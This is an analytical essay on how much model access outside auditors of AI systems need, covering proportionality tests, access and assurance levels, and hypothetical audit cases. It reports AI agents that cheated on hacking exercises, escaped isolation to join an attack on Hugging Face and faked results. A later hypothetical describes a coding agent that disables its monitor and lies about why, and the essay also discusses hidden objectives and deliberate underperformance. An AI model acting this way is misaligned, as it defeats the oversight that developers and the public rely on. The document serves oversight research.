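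On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises whose makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found that they could exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the exercise was scored. Many expected a scorer to read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

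The investigators' first visit lasted two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 different transcripts in total. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not take it from the company's systems themselves.

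To check whether the data was complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Any auditor who depends on a company to select the evidence could use a similar check if there is a second record to compare that evidence with.

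The investigators therefore saw most of the relevant activity on the board, but almost entirely as text. Their main sources were the messages and the transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. The chains of thought were very informative. They showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group's research into cheating. The agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, which probably made it more candid. The record of their actions was less reliable. Agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

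About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some useful experiments. With the model, investigators could have replayed a transcript up to the point where an agent found the message board, told the agent that its task was impossible, and seen whether it still joined in. They could also have recomputed the model's activations to help test whether its written reasons matched its internal processing.

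Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercise itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement's omissions matter more than who chose the questions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They also did not cover the period after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Training records and access to the model would have been most useful for answering these excluded questions.

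More access would also have required more time, because activations would have given the investigators far more material to review. Many transcripts already ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

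OpenAI used its right to redact the published report. It limited quotations from the raw chains of thought to 30, while the investigators' private report had more than 100, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They also admitted that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents, and give investigators access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

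### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. They could also trace a problem to the decisions that caused it, which a team testing a finished model for a week cannot do.

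It is unclear how much of this would be access to internal representations. An evaluator could attend meetings for months without running a probe. Companies also restrict what their own employees can access, and the EU code requires signatories to limit how many people have direct access to unreleased weights. Employee-level access at OpenAI would not have let anyone query the main model in the Hugging Face attack. An agreement meant to include activations would need to list them explicitly.

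Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 to promote the use of Anthropic's products, and NPR found that their press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. In an open letter, evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

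Accenture might have difficulty meeting the legal standards for independence. Under the EU code, an independent evaluator must not depend financially on the company it evaluates. When appointing experts under its own regulation, the Commission would have to consider any recent contract with the developer. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pay its auditor but would bar either from having a financial interest in the other, and a joint business might or might not count as such an interest. None of these rules governs a voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and a firm it chooses.

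Non-profit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR accepts no payment from them for its work but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, so qualified experts with no connections are hard to find. Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would remove the direct payment, though the non-profits would still depend on Anthropic for access.

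### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

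By October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block a Faculty report.

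OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. The Hugging Face report roughly followed this practice. A contract that Reuters saw has stricter written terms, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

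Evaluators have set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The first two conditions can conflict, because evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company considers secret. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The training details that OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report may be an example, since they could help explain why the model behaved as it did. An evaluator can tell readers that something is missing, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement of how much it matters.

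## How to decide what access is proportionate

The European Commission may demand access that is appropriate to its objectives, and companies that sign the Code of Practice promise evaluators "appropriate" access. An auditor cannot tell from either phrase whether a particular audit needs activations. EU law does have a method for deciding how far a law may intrude on people's rights to achieve a worthwhile aim, which is a similar problem.

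### The legal test

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data but allows laws to limit both. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU institutions on such laws, and its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) list the conditions a limit must meet. It must have a clear basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which are separate requirements.

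Deciding whether a measure is proportionate takes four steps: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. Suppose a government wants telephone companies to keep records of everyone's calls to help the police solve serious crimes, which is a legitimate aim. The measure is suitable if the records would help. It is necessary only if nothing less intrusive, such as keeping only suspects' records, would work as well. Even if it is necessary, it fails on balance if the benefit is too small to justify the intrusion on millions of innocent people.

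The EDPS's necessity toolkit (2017) asks legislators to describe the measure, identify the rights it limits and define its objectives before they compare options. The order matters because almost any measure can seem necessary for a vague objective. Legislators should then choose the option that is "genuinely effective and the least intrusive" (EDPS, 2020). A less intrusive option is therefore a reason to reject a more intrusive one only if it is also effective.

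The EDPS wrote this advice for legislators, and it does not bind a company and an auditor who are negotiating a contract. A white-box audit on synthetic prompts may also involve hardly any personal data. The method is still useful for such audits because legislators already have to weigh companies' interests as well as people's privacy, since the Charter also protects intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. Each step translates into a question about model access.

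| Legal step | Question about access |
|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What exactly must the audit find out, and why does it matter? |
| Suitability | Could this access change the answer, and do the auditors have the tools, skill and time to use it? |
| Necessity | Would shallower access, more queries or more time answer the question as well? |
| Balance | With safeguards in place, is the answer worth what users and the company give up? |

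To judge whether access is proportionate, auditors need some measure of how serious an intrusion is. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) lists factors the EU's highest court has considered, including how sensitive the data is, how many people can see it, how precisely they could draw conclusions about someone's private life, whether that person knows, and how many people the measure affects. A probe that secretly infers every user's age and income would be intrusive on nearly all of these factors. Recording every activation from 500 invented prompts would raise none of these privacy concerns, although it might still reveal trade secrets.

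If a measure is disproportionate, the next step in the EDPS's guidelines is to look for safeguards that could make it proportionate. A developer with good reasons not to hand over raw activations should therefore consider running the auditors' probe on its own servers before refusing access altogether.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a whole company.

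| Level | Access to models | Time | Suggested use, or strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different points in training, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities and filter responses | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
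| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator sets, and direct access to the filters | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capabilities, a release that depends on the result, or tools that protect the company's secrets |
| AAL-1 | Queries, chain of thought, logits, filters on or off | A few weeks to a few months | Limited: relies heavily on what the company says |
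| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems | Months | Moderate: can reveal negligence, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | High: can reveal most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Adds tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Very high: can reveal deliberate deception |

Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the three standards in the Code of Practice: AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum for companies that sign the code, and think AL2 is clearly within those companies' reach. But these standards reflect how unusual a kind of access is, not whether an audit needs it. White-box access counts as innovative because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. If companies began to offer it routinely, it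 would no longer count as innovative, but it would be just as useful as before.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which they suggest could be defined as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but call these figures very uncertain. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

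An auditor with less access can also report a weaker conclusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers teams inside a company that check its controls and report to its board. It applies a professional rule that auditors need a minimum level of access to give "reasonable" assurance and can give only "limited" assurance below that level. Auditors who can't get technical access should state that their assurance is limited and explain how the missing evidence affects each conclusion.

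Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's review of OpenAI's method for testing whether people could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from documents, without examining the weights or running its own tests. It could therefore judge whether the method was adequate, but not whether OpenAI had followed it or whether the results were right. Auditors would need interviews and internal records to check that a company followed its method, and access to the model to check the results. Gomez and colleagues add that Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

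The rule comes from internal auditing, but it suits outside auditors just as well, because their readers know less about the company and are more likely to mistake a narrow finding for a broad one.

### What should trigger deeper access

| Trigger | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A jump calls for AL2, and a step-change may call for AL3 | The most advanced companies should aim for AAL-2 | Unexpected gains may call for more frequent audits |
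| Risk | Low systemic risk may allow AL1 | Access should match the risk expected before the audit | The greatest risks come first in the audit plan |
| Suspicion or incident | Not among the triggers for AL1 to AL3 | An incident can prompt a new review | An incident can prompt an extra audit |
| Claim being checked | Deeper access where a release depends on the evaluation | More confidence requires more access | Claims about a model's behaviour require technical information |

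These triggers can require different levels of access. Suppose a developer releases a minor update to a modest chatbot and claims to have removed a backdoor, which made the model misbehave when it received a secret input. The chatbot's capabilities alone would justify only AL1, but queries are a poor way to check this claim because auditors would have to guess the input. Conversely, if a company with the world's most capable model claims that its board approves every release, auditors can check that from minutes and interviews without examining the model's activations.

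The numbered levels also do not match. Brundage and colleagues include logits at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues do not provide token probabilities until AL2 or raw logits until AL3. AL2 also omits activations, even though Charnock and colleagues class some access to them as grey-box. An AL3 evaluation might last six weeks and concern one model, whereas AAL-3 requires auditors to spend years examining the whole company. A developer that offered six weeks of white-box access would meet much of AL3 but fall far short of AAL-3.

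The sources also differ on whether one resource can replace another, but their positions are compatible because the answer depends on the audit question. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", giving backdoors as an example, though they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes trade access for queries, for instance when measuring a fairness gap but not when catching swapped answers.

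The triggers conflict less if each one is used for a different part of the decision. The claim should determine the kind of access, because some claims are about outputs and others are about reasons, records or hidden states. The risk, including the model's capabilities, should determine how confident the auditors need to be, and so how much time and money they should spend. Suspicion should determine how much they rely on good behaviour in ordinary tests.

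The three cases below are hypothetical. The answers are original reasoning, not the conclusions of any published scheme.

### A hiring classifier checked for group differences

An employer uses a classifier to choose which applicants to interview. The law permits a gap of up to five percentage points between the selection rates for men and women, and an auditor must determine whether the classifier's gap is larger.

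To answer this, the auditors need only permission to query the classifier, the cut-off score the employer uses, and a description of who applies. If the classifier selects about half of all applicants, the auditors could use 4,800 applications from each sex to measure the gap to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. More applications would narrow that margin. The auditors would need almost no computing power. Activations would barely help, so a request for them would fail at the necessity step even if the employer had no trade secrets to protect.

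Access to internals might help if the auditors suspected that the developer was giving them answers from a classifier other than the one the employer uses. They could check this less intrusively by sending a few hundred of the same applications through the employer's live system without warning and comparing the decisions. They should ask for logits or activations only if they cannot do this.

Applicants have more to lose here than the developer. The auditors should use invented applications when they are realistic enough. If the auditors need real ones, the employer should remove names and contact details first, and the auditors should delete their copies when the audit ends. The developer should not be able to tell which queries belong to the audit.

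Two weeks should be enough for the test, with most of that time spent assembling a realistic set of applications. The auditors should repeat it each year and whenever the employer changes the classifier or its cut-off. Their report should give the classifier's version and cut-off, the number and source of the applications, the measured gap with its margin of error, and any groups of applicants they did not test. It should also state that they did not examine why the classifier rejects people.

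### A minor update to a low-risk model

A railway company runs a chatbot that answers questions about tickets. An outside team audited it last year, and the developer has now retrained it on new fares and refund rules. The auditors need to find out whether the new version is materially worse than the one that passed.

Auditors can check whether an update has introduced new failures by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions of the model and comparing the replies. They also need the system prompt and a list of what changed. If they send 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a realistic set and find no new failures, they can be 95% confident that new failures affect fewer than about one such prompt in 1,000. Having the old version saves a great deal of work because the auditors can concentrate on the replies that differ.

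This is less than AL1, which Charnock and colleagues designed for frontier models and which includes a helpful-only version and at least 20 business days. A ticketing chatbot that has passed a full audit needs neither when its fares change, and five working days would be reasonable. Cost matters too. A developer that updated its chatbot every two weeks and commissioned an AAL-1 audit each time would spend $7.8 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate.

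Someone has to check that the update is minor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a seemingly modest change, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can materially alter its risks. If the chatbot can now issue refunds itself, the auditors should treat it as a new system. An unexplained change in its behaviour is another reason to look further, perhaps by comparing the two versions' activations on the prompts where their answers differ.

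Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise the failure rate by one in 1,000, ten updates could raise it by one in 100 even though each passes a comparison with the version before it. The auditors should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full audit, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

The safeguards can be light because invented prompts expose no customer data and the auditors receive nothing secret except perhaps the system prompt, which a confidentiality agreement can cover. The audit report should name both model versions and the earlier audit it relies on, repeat that audit's limits, and state who decided that the update was minor and on what evidence.

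### A frontier model suspected of a concealed objective

A frontier model working as a coding agent switches off a program that monitors it. It writes in its chain of thought that the program was faulty, which is false. It has behaved well in every test since. Auditors need to find out whether the model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and whether it hides that goal when it recognises a test.

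The developer should immediately preserve the exact version of the model, its inputs and the logs, so that the auditors can recompute the activations later. The auditors can then replay the episode up to just before the model acted and vary the details, for example by telling the model that the monitor works perfectly or that nobody will read the logs. They should also use the black-box tools that worked best in *AuditBench*, such as having the model write the user's next message. None of these steps exposes the model's design.

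Queries might reveal a hidden objective, but they can't rule one out if the model recognises tests. More data therefore can't replace deeper access in this case. More computing power would speed up the work but wouldn't solve this problem. Training records could replace some access to internals, for instance if they showed that the developer had accidentally rewarded the model for avoiding monitors.

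Two further experiments require reading and changing activations. The auditors could suppress any representation of being tested and then test the model. They could also compare the activations behind the false explanation with those behind explanations known to be honest. The least access that could answer the question is therefore queries to the exact model, the records of the incident and of training, and the ability to read and change activations on the developer's servers. The auditors do not need their own copy of the weights. They should have to give a further reason for access to fine-tuning or gradients, such as evidence that the model is hiding an ability.

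Suitability is the weakest point in the case for this access, since white-box tools added little on average in *AuditBench*. The auditors should first try their tools on models in which researchers have planted an objective, and report how often they find it. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the suspect model has a concealed objective, and their tools find half of the planted ones and never raise a false alarm. If they then find nothing, the chance falls only to

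(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

A clean result would be useful, but it would not justify saying that the model has no concealed objective. Real objectives may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case a clean result would reduce the chance of a concealed objective by less.

Such deep access calls for strict safeguards. The weights should stay where they are, and the auditors should work on a separate copy of the model that the developer later deletes. The developer should not record the auditors' tests or train the model on them. The auditors should read users' conversations only if they are part of the incident, and use invented prompts for everything else. The suspicion concerns one model, so it does not justify reading the states of the company's other models.

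About three months would be reasonable for the audit, with two weeks for the incident records and queries, a month for the training records, and the rest for experiments on the activations. That is longer than the minimum for AL3 and about as long as an AAL-2 audit. The developer should meanwhile keep the model away from sensitive systems, so that nobody has a reason to rush the auditors.

The audit report should state the model version, the experiments, the tools' success rate on planted objectives, and every request the developer refused or only partly met. If the developer refused access to activations, the auditors could still report how the model behaved, but they should not give an opinion on whether it behaves well only because it recognises tests.

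### Whether anyone can judge necessity before looking

Auditors may not know that they need a model's activations until they have seen them. Cen and Alur's approach also faces this objection. A judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant has the same difficulty, and relies on the evidence available at the time. Auditors can do the same if they receive access in stages and use the results of each stage to justify the next.

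Such an arrangement works best if both sides agree on the triggers beforehand. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to state the conditions for expanding, reducing or ending access. For the coding agent, the triggers might include a replay in which the model again misdescribes what it did, or a change in its behaviour when a prompt no longer looks like a test. After a trigger, the developer would have to open the next stage within a few days, without new negotiations. Each stage can also have its own limits. Gomez and colleagues report that when Apollo Research studied OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for signs of scheming, it received their chains of thought for a fixed period and at a restricted rate.

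But staged access will miss flaws that leave no trace in the early stages. Suppose the first stage raises a warning for 60% of the models that have a serious hidden flaw, and white-box tests find the flaw in 70% of the flawed models that auditors examine. A staged audit would find 42% of the flaws (0.6 × 0.7), while auditors who went straight to white-box tests would find 70%. A staged audit that also gave white-box tests to a random fifth of the models without a warning would find about 48%.

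Missing more flaws may be acceptable for a ticketing chatbot, where a failure does limited harm and deep audits of every update would be wasteful. It is much harder to accept for a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. Staged access therefore suits low and moderate risks, or cases where an incident has already given auditors a reason to look. Where the possible harm is very great, auditors should be able to begin with deep access.

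### Whether a flexible test favours the company

The developer knows what its own tests found, how it trained the model and what the activations might reveal. An auditor who has to prove that access is necessary may need the facts the developer is withholding. Charnock and colleagues' scheme does little about this, because it leaves companies to consider the risks of their own models and choose a level of access. They also leave to future research the question of which conditions should require deeper access.

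When a developer and an auditor disagree about access, a third party could decide. Brundage and colleagues call for independent mediation to settle these disputes quickly, so that the audit is not delayed or obstructed. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with standards approved by a government. This body could arbitrate disputes over access. The arbitrator would need to see some confidential material and have technical knowledge that few people outside AI companies have. There should also be a deadline for the decision, since a company could otherwise defeat a request by prolonging the dispute until the model is released.

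If a company refuses access, auditors following Gomez and colleagues' rule would give a more limited conclusion. This is honest, but a company might happily accept it if customers and investors read only the headline. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company unless it had adequate justification. A developer that refused without such justification to share the activations from the coding agent's false explanation could then expect auditors to report that its denial of a concealed objective was unsupported. The exception for adequate justification matters because privacy law or export controls may prevent a company from showing some material to some auditors.

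A flexible test can still have precise rules. The EDPS advises that the more serious an intrusion is, the clearer and more detailed the rules should be. A law could fix the questions, the deadlines and who decides, so that only the answers vary from case to case.

A rule for deciding what access is proportionate could specify who has to prove what. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) proposes rules that do this in another field, the regulation of systems that infer people's mental states, such as software that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions, asked in a fixed order, determine whether a use falls into one of three tiers of duties or is presumptively prohibited. Anyone who wants an exception must prove that it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that no less restrictive alternative exists. Horiuchi describes these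 rules as provisional and has not tested them in practice.

For audits of high-risk models, the burden of proof should depend on who stands to lose from access. Above a set threshold of risk, the law could presume that auditors may examine a model's activations on invented prompts, and a developer that objected would have to show that a less revealing method would work as well. This is fair because the developer has the relevant facts and safeguards can protect most of its secrets. Auditors should not see users' private conversations unless they show why they need them, since the users are not there to object.

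The threshold should depend on facts that a developer can't easily disguise, such as development spending, the computing power used in training, and whether the model can act on outside systems without approval. Test scores are a poor choice because a model that deliberately underperformed could escape the audit meant to catch it. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and companies may try to stay just below it, so a serious incident should also bring a model within the presumption.
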